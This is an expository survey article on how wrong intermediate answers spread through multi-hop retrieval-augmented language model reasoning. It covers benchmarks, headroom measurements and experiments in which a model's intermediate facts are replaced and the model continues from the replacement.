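# Correcting Wrong Intermediate Answers in Retrieval-Based Language Model Reasoning

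## How a wrong intermediate answer spreads through a chain of reasoning

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. To answer a question that requires several facts, it usually finds one fact and uses it to find the next, until it reaches an answer. If an early fact is wrong, the answer can be false even if every later step is sound. One family of methods tries to prevent this by checking each intermediate answer against an outside source of knowledge, replacing any that are wrong, and having the model continue from the replacement.

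This kind of step-by-step working is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output, and got models to write one by including a few worked examples in the prompt. The simpler questions a model answers along the way are sub-questions, and their answers are sub-answers. A chain is the whole sequence of sub-questions and sub-answers and the reasoning that connects them. A hallucination is a statement by the model that is false or unsupported by its sources, and it can occur anywhere in a chain.

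What a model remembers from training may be outdated or incomplete, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives it relevant text to read. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model answers from those passages. One search is enough if one passage holds the answer. A multi-hop question needs two or more facts from different places, and finding each fact is called a hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A system must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, before it can look for his birthday. Researchers call a connecting entity like Yorke a bridge entity.

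A single search with the original question tends to miss passages that can be found only with an intermediate answer. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) reports that such a search retrieved all the needed passages for only 7% of three-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, while systems that alternate between searching and answering did so for 19–41%. The study used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6. The alternating systems do better because each sub-answer supplies the name for the next search, so a wrong sub-answer misdirects that search.

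### The usual benchmarks

HotpotQA, one of four question collections that recur in this research, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the sentences that support each answer. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates, each with its reasoning path written out as database entries of the form (person, father, other person). For ComplexWebQuestions, described in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) used rules to complicate queries to Freebase, a large database of facts, and had crowd workers rephrase the results as 34,689 natural questions.

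*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is the strictest of the four about dependence between steps. It joins single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and excludes combinations in which a model could answer the later part without the earlier. HotpotQA includes a question with this kind of shortcut. The solver is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of a book and then name the satirical novel he is best known for, but the accompanying text mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the first hop is unnecessary. If a benchmark has many such shortcuts, wrong sub-answers will look harmless because a model can still get the final answer right.

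### One question, four hops

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 967 expert-reviewed, four-hop questions, with a gold answer (the one recorded as correct) for every hop. One question, simplified here, is: "In the country of citizenship of the playwright who wrote *Candida* (1894), which political party was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to pick a three-member committee from seven candidates?" The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin.

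| Hop | Sub-question | Gold answer | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Candida*? | Bernard Shaw | nothing earlier |
| 2 | What is Shaw's country of citizenship? | Ireland | hop 1 |
| 3 | How many three-member committees can seven candidates form? | 35 | nothing earlier |
| 4 | Which Irish party began 35 years before 1968? | Fine Gael | hops 2 and 3 |

The count is 7 × 6 × 5 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 35, and 1968 − 35 = 1933, the year Fine Gael began.

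Suppose the model multiplies seven by six, stops there, and writes 42. The next step correctly subtracts 42 from 1968 and gets 1926. Fianna Fáil was founded that year and is one of the options, so the model picks it. The only mistake is at hop 3, and everything after it is true or follows validly from what came before. The scoring guide for Omanic's reviewers favors wrong options like this one, which a solver could reach through a plausible slip partway. A cruder mistake might have done less harm. If the model had forgotten to divide and written 210, the year would have been 1758, when there were no Irish parties of this kind, and the model might have noticed the problem and checked its earlier steps.

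### Why the error spreads

A model that writes a chain of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ in response to a question q draws them from a probability that factors like this:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | q, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a step given the question and all the steps before it. The expression has no term for whether those earlier steps are true. Once "42" is in the text, the model continues from it just as it continues from "Shaw", and the most likely continuation of a text that has just counted 42 committees uses that number. This spread of an error to later steps that depend on it is called propagation. It doesn't always happen, since a model can go back and revise an earlier step. A model can also generate further false statements to fit the first, an effect known as hallucination snowballing.

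In an older experiment, Wei, Wang and colleagues had LaMDA 137B, a Google model, write its chain of thought after the answer instead of before it. On grade-school math problems, accuracy was then about the same as with no chain at all. This suggests that the steps normally help because the answer comes after them and can draw on them. A wrong step can influence the answer in the same way.

The table's last column shows which later steps an error can affect. Trivedi and colleagues treat a multi-hop question as a graph whose arrows run from each step to the steps that rely on its output. A miscount at hop 3 affects hop 4 but not the country, and a wrong author at hop 1 can affect hops 2 and 4 but not the count. They also estimate that if a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and has no shortcut, it gets a k-hop question right with probability at most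 pᵏ. At 90% per step, the bound for four hops is about 66%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so this is only a rough guide to how errors accumulate.

Retrieval gives errors a second way to spread. In a multi-hop system, the query for each new search may depend on what earlier hops produced, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out formally. A false sub-answer therefore affects what the model reads next, as well as serving as a premise for later steps. Shaw was a Dubliner who spent most of his life in England, so a model could easily answer "United Kingdom" at hop 2. The system then searches for a British party that began in 1933 and retrieves passages about British politics. The passage about Fine Gael is in the collection, but the query no longer points to it, and a model choosing among four options with mostly British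 material may well settle on the Labour Party.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, describe the same problem in a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but a system can settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. They call this search drift, a term that also covers dropping a sub-question or searching again for facts the system has already found. In their tests on MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, between 66% and 69% of a strong baseline's wrong answers came after a search that missed at least one required passage, and the share rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop ones.

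To find out how many of those passages could have been retrieved with better queries, the study kept the retriever and documents the same and gave the system a running checklist of open sub-questions. With one of the two retrievers tested, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 per 1,000 questions, but accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 50.2%. The drop in missing-evidence failures probably overstates the improvement in retrieval. When the system ticked off a sub-question too early, the study counted the failure as a reasoning error even if a passage was still missing. The baseline had no checklist, so none of its failures could be counted this way. Still, a better query could have fetched each required passage that only the checklist system found.

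Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, that a wrong premise can also bring back evidence that seems to confirm it. With the miscount, for example, a search for an Irish party that began in 1926 returns an accurate passage on Fianna Fáil, which gives the final step of the chain a source. A reader who checked only that step against its citation would accept it.

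Some intermediate errors don't change the final answer. A model that credits *Candida* to W. B. Yeats, another Irish writer, still gets Ireland at hop 2 and Fine Gael at hop 4. A score based only on final answers counts this as a full success, despite the wrong step. In the first chain-of-thought experiments, Wei, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA 137B and found that two were correct by coincidence.

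### Three faults that call for different repairs

All the errors so far have been wrong answers to the right sub-questions (42 for the committees, the United Kingdom for the country). Checking an answer against something reliable can expose this kind of mistake.

A chain can also go wrong because the model chose a bad sub-question. Suppose it has found Ireland and 1933, and then asks which party was in power in Ireland that year. The answer, Fianna Fáil, is correct, so checking it reveals no error, but the chain's final answer is still wrong. In a real case reported by Kang and Li, the question was who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. LogicRAG, a system that plans its sub-questions in advance, planned to look up the label of the theme's composer instead. Sub-questions can also be badly timed or badly worded. LogicRAG searched for the city where "the performer"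 had formed a band before it had identified the performer, and other systems leave a placeholder in a sub-question after the name has become known. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that a system called Reason-RAG aimed a sub-question at the television network NBC when it needed CBS, ran the same useless search four times, and then made something up.

Finally, the model may ask the right sub-questions and answer them correctly, but draw a false inference from the answers. For example, it has Shaw, Ireland and 35, but miscalculates 1968 − 35 as 1923 instead of 1933 and names Cumann na nGaedheal, which was founded in 1923. Kang and Li report a clearer case with GPT-4o-mini. The question was where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where a certain musician's band formed. The system (IRCoT, which keeps everything it has retrieved in one long prompt) had all three necessary passages, and its reasoning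 even stated that the band was based in Toronto. It then followed an irrelevant passage about Philadelphia and gave the Philadelphia terminal.

Researchers classify these failures in different ways. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026), for example, separates badly formed sub-questions from error propagation. This distinction is useful, but propagation is what happens after a fault, and any of the three faults can start it. The faults can also be hard to tell apart in a finished chain. "United Kingdom" might be a wrong answer to a question about citizenship or a correct answer to a careless question about where Shaw lived, and a reader can tell which only from a record of the sub-question as the model worded it.

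### The correction loop

Correction, in the sense used in this field, means replacing a sub-answer with one taken from or checked against an external source. An early and clear version is the system that Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) built in *Knowledge-Driven CoT* around ChatGPT. Its loop has five moves:

1. Ask: the model writes the next sub-question.
2. Answer: the model gives its own sub-answer.
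3. Check: a retriever finds relevant material, and a reader extracts a candidate answer from it.
4. Replace if wrong: a verifier keeps the model's sub-answer or overwrites it.
5. Continue: the model writes its next step from whichever answer now stands in the chain.

On the *Candida* question, the verifier would accept "Shaw". At hop 2, the retriever finds a biography and the reader extracts "Ireland" from it. The verifier then replaces "United Kingdom" with "Ireland", so the next search is for Irish parties.

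Retrieving documents can correct the country, but it cannot be relied on to correct the arithmetic in hop 3. A search for the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven candidates will find pages that explain how to count combinations, but the reader can't extract the answer, 35, unless one of those pages contains the same worked exercise. For this hop, the loop needs a calculator or a few lines of code in place of the retriever and reader, and some component has to recognize that the sub-question requires calculation.

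The loop also checks only sub-answers. Wang and colleagues deliberately left the final answer to the model because they wanted to supervise the steps leading up to it. They found that ChatGPT could still hallucinate reasoning after the system had given it precise sub-answers. They suggested, among other things, that later work also supervise the sub-questions.

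## How much of the final error comes from wrong intermediate answers

A correction loop adds searches and model calls to every question, and it can fix only the final errors caused by wrong intermediate answers. Developers can estimate how many such errors there are before building the loop, using a benchmark with a gold answer for every hop and two runs of the model.

### Two runs and a subtraction

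In the first run, called chain evaluation, the model answers each step using its own earlier sub-answers, right or wrong. In the second, called gold-prefix evaluation, it answers the same step using the gold answers to all earlier steps. On the *Candida* question, a model that got hops 2 and 3 wrong would answer hop 4 using its own "United Kingdom" and 42 in the first run, and the gold "Ireland" and 35 in the second. If it gives the correct answer, Fine Gael, only in the second run, the earlier errors caused its wrong answer in the first. If it names Fianna Fáil both times, correcting the earlier errors was not enough to fix the final answer.

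Perfect correction of the earlier answers would turn the first run into the second. The difference between the two error rates at a step is therefore the most that such correction can recover there, and it is convenient to call it the headroom:

headroom = (error rate in chain evaluation) − (error rate in gold-prefix evaluation) = w × (a − b)

Here w is the share of chains that reach the step with at least one wrong earlier answer, a is the error rate on those chains, and b is the error rate on the same questions with gold earlier answers. Chains whose earlier answers were already right contribute nothing to headroom, apart from random variation between runs. Headroom is small if early errors are rare, if they are mostly harmless, or if the step is so hard that the model fails it even with gold earlier answers.

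Because both runs use the same questions, the margin of error depends mainly on how many questions only one run gets right. If that happens on 10% of 400 questions, the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. That is small enough to distinguish a headroom of 5 points from zero, but not a headroom of 5 points from 3.

The subtraction leaves out any gain from checking the answer at the step itself. For the last hop, that means checking the final answer, which the loop in *Knowledge-Driven CoT* deliberately left to the model.

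### Omanic: 4.7 points out of 33

Gu and colleagues ran this comparison on Omanic's 967 four-hop questions and called the gold-prefix run "independent evaluation". They built the questions by extending two-hop MuSiQue questions with Wikidata facts, and every question includes at least one hop that requires counting, arithmetic or comparing quantities. They tested 25 models on the full questions and published step-level results for 15 proprietary ones, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

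Each model answered under direct prompting, where it had to return only the letter of one of four options, and under chain-of-thought prompting, where it reasoned step by step first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fully comply with the letter-only instruction, and its direct answers averaged 611 tokens, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models.

| Model | Prompting | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
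|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | direct | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | step by step | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | step by step | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | step by step | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

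Under direct prompting, the error rate at step 4 in chain evaluation averaged 33.0% across models, 4.7 points higher than with gold earlier answers. Perfectly correcting the first three hops would therefore eliminate about one in seven of the errors at step 4. In the rest, the model fails the step 4 sub-question even when all earlier answers are correct.

The headroom formula can be used to estimate roughly how much harm each early error does. In the direct rows of the table, the accuracies for steps 1 to 3 multiply to between 63% and 70%, so perhaps a third of chains reach step 4 with an error. If that holds for the average model, an early error raises the error rate at step 4 by only about 14 points (4.7 ÷ 0.33). The effect is probably this small partly because the questions are multiple-choice. If a model reaches step 4 with the wrong answer "United Kingdom", the options still include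 Fine Gael, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so it can infer that the question is about Ireland. A system that has to search and then write its own answer has no list of options to infer this from.

### Failures with every sub-answer right

Gu and colleagues also grouped the full questions by how many of the four sub-questions a model had answered wrongly. When the model answered all four correctly, its accuracy on the full question under direct prompting was still only about 60%.

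That figure is too high an estimate of the problem for a correction loop, because a model under direct prompting has to find and combine four facts without writing any of them down. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy in the same group by 21.9 points, to roughly 82%. The remaining share, roughly 18%, is a better estimate of what a loop would leave unsolved, because a loop also makes the model write out its steps.

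Step-by-step prompting helped less as the number of wrong sub-answers rose, and with three wrong it lowered the score by 0.7 points. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor, meaning that step-by-step reasoning helps a model combine the facts it has but doesn't supply the ones it lacks. Retrieval might supply them, and this is the best argument in the Omanic data for combining fact correction with step-by-step reasoning. However, the groups contain different questions, and those with three wrong sub-answers may simply be harder to reason through.

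In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions about dates and the order of events. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model had given each underlying fact consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. On questions that combine two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, while DeepHermes-3, a model trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 47% of the time. Each result is based on about 20 questions. With six facts to combine, every model that reached the test failed at least two-thirds of the time. Letting the models reason step by step cut the failures to between a third and a fifth, which fits the Omanic pattern.

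### Headroom in a system that searches

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for a system that retrieves its evidence, in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. Their benchmark has 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business, whose answers are spread across database tables and free text such as reviews. Their system, RetailRAG, plans a series of database queries and text searches and passes each result to the next. In their main comparison, they ran it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. To locate its failures, they gave it the correct information for one part of the process at a time.

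At the deepest of the benchmark's three levels, gold intermediate answers raised accuracy from 38.1% to 50.2% on table-only questions, from 22.1% to 43.3% on text-only questions, and from 25.5% to 46.9% on questions that use both. These gains of 12 to 21 points are several times the headroom in Omanic. In this system, a wrong intermediate answer also makes the next query search for the wrong thing, and there are no options to correct it.

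Even with every intermediate answer correct, the model still got about half or more of these questions wrong. When Choi and colleagues instead supplied the gold evidence for every hop, accuracy rose to between 97% and 99%. The model could answer from the evidence when it had it, so most of the remaining errors came from failing to find it.

In one case, gold intermediate answers lowered accuracy, from 56.1% to 46.9% on second-level questions that use only tables. Choi and colleagues give no reason. A correct value can still do harm if, for example, the next query needs it in another form. The gold-prefix run therefore estimates the ceiling for a real pipeline, and a builder should check individual cases before relying on it.

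Gold-prefix runs like Omanic's also miss errors in how the model would have split the question, because they give it the gold sub-questions as well as the gold answers. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured these errors separately on the 2,417 questions of MuSiQue's development set. When asked to write the whole decomposition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the gold steps, GPT-5 93%, DeepSeek V4-Flash 86% and Llama-3.1-70B 80%. On four-hop questions, the Llama model recovered only 59% and left out about one step per question. These figures may be slightly too low, because the study matched steps by similarity of wording and could have missed valid splits that differed from the benchmark's. For a weaker model, though, a headroom figure based on gold sub-questions clearly leaves out a large share of the failures.

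### False facts in reasoning traces

Most benchmarks have no gold answer for every step. A natural substitute is to check the facts in a model's reasoning and compare the chains that contain errors with those that don't. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, did this on a large scale with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Nearly all the questions are single-hop. They sampled 100 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, for each question.

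To audit a trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracted its factual statements, and further model calls removed those that restated the question or revealed the answer. Without the filter for answers, a trace that stated a wrong final answer would have counted as containing a false intermediate fact, making the comparison circular. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each remaining fact separately with web search. A trace counted as clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if any was wrong. The study dropped traces that had no facts or that the checker couldn't settle. People reviewed 20 of the fact labels, a small sample for an audit of this size, and agreed with all of them. The checker also had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some of the "false" facts may be true but obscure.

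On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These differences of 15 and about 39 points may not equal the improvement from correcting the false facts.

But an obscure question tends to produce both false facts and false answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared hallucinated and clean traces within each question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those on which both kinds always succeeded or always failed. They then plotted each question's success rate on hallucinated traces against its success rate on clean ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which they interpreted as a gap that persists after controlling for difficulty. There probably is such a gap, but a slope below 1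 is weak evidence for it. Some of the clean-trace rates, which are on the horizontal axis, are based on as few as ten traces, and random error in those rates flattens the fitted line even if there is no effect. The average difference within questions would have been easier to interpret.

They also simulated how much a system would gain by answering only from good traces. Expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 27.9% when choosing from all traces, 30.2% from traces that stated any facts, and 31.3% from traces whose facts were all correct. The corresponding figures on EntityQuestions were 56.9%, 58.4%, and 59.8%. Requiring the facts to be correct therefore added 1.1 and 1.4 points to the gain from choosing traces that stated facts, far less than 15 and 39.

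None of these figures measures the effect of correcting an intermediate answer. In one of the study's examples, the model finds the tenth king of Nepal by listing the kings in order. Suppose that in another trace it names the wrong sixth king. It may be recalling the whole list poorly in that trace, and may get the tenth king wrong for the same reason. Correcting the sixth name would then leave the cause of the final error in place. Selecting a trace without errors doesn't isolate the effect of a correction either, because it replaces the whole trace. To measure that effect, an experiment has to change the wrong fact and keep everything else the same.

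*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) gives two very different estimates of how much wrong passages lower the success rate of a retriever that collects passages one at a time for MuSiQue questions. The retriever found a missing passage in 67% of cases when everything it had collected so far was right, and in 28% when it had already picked up a wrong passage, a gap of 39 points. Deleting the wrong passages and letting the retriever try again raised its success rate by 11 points, from 20.8% to 32.1%. Much of the 39-point gap arose because wrong passages turned up more often on harder questions.

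### The compounding formula

Arguments for correction often start from the bound that Trivedi and colleagues gave, which is pⁿ for a chain of n independent steps, each correct with probability p. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the familiar version of this argument for language models to Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to single tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from the same arithmetic that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If a checker raised p from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of getting ten steps right would rise from 35% to 60%.

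The probability that all n steps are correct is always p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that all the earlier steps were. These probabilities are far from equal in Omanic, where each model in the table is 13 to 20 points less accurate on step 4 than on step 3.

For those three models, the four step accuracies multiply to 42–48% under direct prompting and 65–67% with step-by-step reasoning. Actual accuracy on the full questions was slightly higher, at 45–55% and 71–73%. The comparison is approximate because Gu and colleagues don't specify whether the earlier answers in these step tests were gold or the model's own. The product also leaves out two effects that pull in opposite directions. A model can fail the full question after getting every step right, which lowers actual accuracy. It can also get a step wrong and still pick the right option, which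 raises it. With four options, luck alone could account for the whole excess over the product.

Models released since mid-2026 provide one case that fits the formula and one that doesn't. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had one copy of a model identify a secretly chosen paragraph among as many as 1,024 by asking yes/no questions of another copy, which saw only the target. Each doubling of the set adds one question, so 1,024 paragraphs take ten. For the best five of six models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), the pooled win rate over n questions closely followed pⁿ with p = 0.928, which gives about 47% at ten questions. Failures were no more common in late rounds than in early ones, and a failure in one round didn't make another more likely in the next. The game is close to the formula's ideal case because every round counts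 and a single wrong "no" rules out the target with no sign to the questioner.

When steps are less tightly linked, a chain can succeed more often than the product of its steps' success rates. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. Models completed 74% of the 20-task chains that at least one model could pass, while multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks would give 41%. Part of the gap arises because the scoring checks only the last task and the earlier tasks it depends on, so an agent can skip or fail the others and still pass.

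Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, on finance questions. The models answered from a folder that held only the relevant documents, which removed most of the search problem. All of them scored 100% on two-hop questions. If p were constant, they would also have scored 100% on longer questions, but they scored between 55% and 86% on five-hop questions. The test had only seven five-hop questions, each run three times, and the scores don't show which hop failed.

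pⁿ is therefore useful to builders as a baseline, much as the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats it, but it is a poor way to forecast how much a checker will help. That forecast requires knowing how accurate each step is when its inputs are correct, and roughly how often the chain fails for other reasons. Those other reasons can account for most failures even in long chains. In 77% of the failed runs that Wan and colleagues analyzed, the agent did all the required work correctly but got the final report wrong.

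## What a replaced answer does to the steps after it

Several groups have changed one statement in a model's answer and let the model continue from there, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, replacing a wrong fact with another wrong fact prevented as many later errors as replacing it with the right one.

### Errors that a model can recognize

The research began with the observation that models generate justifications for their own wrong answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models, started more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 40%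 of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

The models tested by Zhang and colleagues always followed a wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is actually 9685). When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this effect hallucination snowballing.

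Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, but in the wrong answers that remained, snowballing now started from a wrong sub-answer inside the chain. For example, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then invented the third.

The recognition rates may overstate what the models knew. Every number in the prime set was prime, so a model that tends to answer "no" would get the main question wrong and then correctly deny that 13 is a factor. More importantly for correction, Zhang and colleagues never replaced the early mistake, so their results can't show how many of the later claims would have been true if it had been corrected.

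### Replacing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) replaced wrong intermediate answers. They gave 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions, to gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and based at least one more claim on it. They removed 17 in which the model hedged or refused, which left 111, 72 of them from ALLaM-2-7B.

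One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The gold answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but gpt-oss-120b named another engineer and went on to supply an employer and a city where the lamp was demonstrated. The study compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the model received | Name in the arc-lamp answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: original | the question | the model's own wrong engineer |
| B: correct fact | its answer up to the error, then the gold answer | Ichisuke Fujioka |
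| C: isolated question | the question again, without its earlier answer | whatever the model gave |
| D: different wrong fact | its answer up to the error, then another wrong answer | Shoichi Tanaka |

For A, B and D, two annotators who did not know the condition read the text after the error and counted the claims that the reference contradicted or did not support. An answer with at least one such claim was classed as having a downstream error, and the annotators agreed closely on which answers had one (Cohen's κ = 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The analysis excluded 17 continuations in which the model refused to go on, 5 after the correct fact and 12 after the wrong one.

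Inserting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a downstream error from 92.5% to 48.1% and the average number of failing claims from 1.70 to 0.75. The share fell for all three models, although gpt-oss-120b had too few answers for its drop to be reliable by itself. The continuations were about as long as the originals, so shorter output doesn't explain the drop in errors.

But the different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one. On the 97 items where the model continued in both conditions, 60.8% of answers had no downstream error after the wrong fact, compared with 54.6% after the correct one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The sample is too small to prove that the two are equal, but a large benefit from the correct fact is unlikely on this measure, since a rough 95% interval runs from a 5-point advantage for the correct fact to an 18-point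 advantage for the wrong one.

When asked the question in isolation, the models gave the correct answer on only 2 of the 111 items. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that a model continues from its earlier wrong claim even though it could otherwise answer correctly, therefore doesn't fit these answers. A model that can't name the lamp's developer probably can't name the place where it was demonstrated either, whichever developer's name it has to continue from.

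Sadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. The original wrong name may have supported a story about an employer and a city that would not fit any other name. Or some of the later claims may have been inventions that had little to do with the name, and the model happened to produce fewer when it continued from a new text.

How the study selected answers gives some support to the second explanation. It included an answer only if the model had gone on to build a claim on its error, so the error rate in condition A was bound to be high. The new continuations were not selected this way, so some improvement was likely whatever the replacement said. A useful further control would have been to reword the original wrong fact, without correcting it, and let the model continue. If errors had still fallen by about half, changing the fact would have had little to do with the drop.

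### True corrections, false corrections and timing

In math, accuracy depended heavily on whether a correction was true. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added false equations to math questions, as a confused student might, and measured accuracy only on questions the model had solved without them. They forced the first reasoning step to contain a true correction of the equations, a false one, or none. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three models in this experiment. The figures for true corrections are calculated from the study's reported relative gains.

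| Model | No false equations | False equations | True correction at step 1 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 70.7 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.4 | 38.3 | 77.2 | 102% |

With a false correction or none, the 1B model's accuracy fell by 35% in relative terms, and the larger two gained only 8% and 29%. Even a true correction didn't restore any model's original accuracy. These are small models from 2024, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current systems, but the difference between true and false corrections is clear.

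Feng and colleagues also inserted the true correction at later points in the chain. It helped most in the first tenth of the steps and less the later it came. For the 1B model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. This is probably because the earlier wrong steps remained in the chain, so a late correction was contradicted by those steps as well as by the false equations in the question. A loop that replaces each sub-answer before the model writes the next step avoids much of this buildup of wrong steps. Feng and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to make its corrections in the first step.

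Early checking also helps because errors become harder to detect as text is reworked. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false figures through a four-stage pipeline in which each AI agent passed its work to the next. At first, a checker could compare a figure directly with a reference value, but by the end the figure was part of an approved conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate had fallen by 21 points. The share of false claims that survived was 42 points lower with checks between the stages than with the same tools applied only at the end. The first check between stages caught 75% of all false claims.

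### Why the replacement has to be true

The results from Sadi and Feng can both be right because they measure different things. Sadi and colleagues count false or unsupported claims that come after the replaced fact. An answer that wrongly names Shoichi Tanaka as the engineer but contains no false claims after that counts as free of downstream errors. Feng and colleagues score the final answer on problems that the model can solve, where a true premise lets it use its existing knowledge.

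In a multi-hop chain, the replaced fact also determines which facts the model needs next. On the *Candida* question, suppose the verifier replaces "United Kingdom" with "France" instead of "Ireland". The model could then look for a French party that began in 1933, find a real one and describe it accurately, but its answer to the question would still be wrong.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured how often a model's final answer follows from a replaced intermediate answer, using synthetic questions of two to six hops. The questions were about invented entities, so the model couldn't rely on memory, and the prompt contained all the necessary facts. In chains that the model had completed correctly, they replaced one intermediate entity with another and worked out which final answer should follow. Qwen3-4B gave that answer after 88.2%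 of the replacements, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B after 67.6%.

They also changed the model's internal representation of the entity at the point where it wrote the step, without changing the text. With Qwen3-4B, this led to the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, so the model was using the stated entity most of the time. For a system that edits text, though, the 88.2% from replacing the entity in the text is more relevant. After the remaining replacements, about one in eight, Qwen3-4B either kept its old answer or gave one that matched neither entity.

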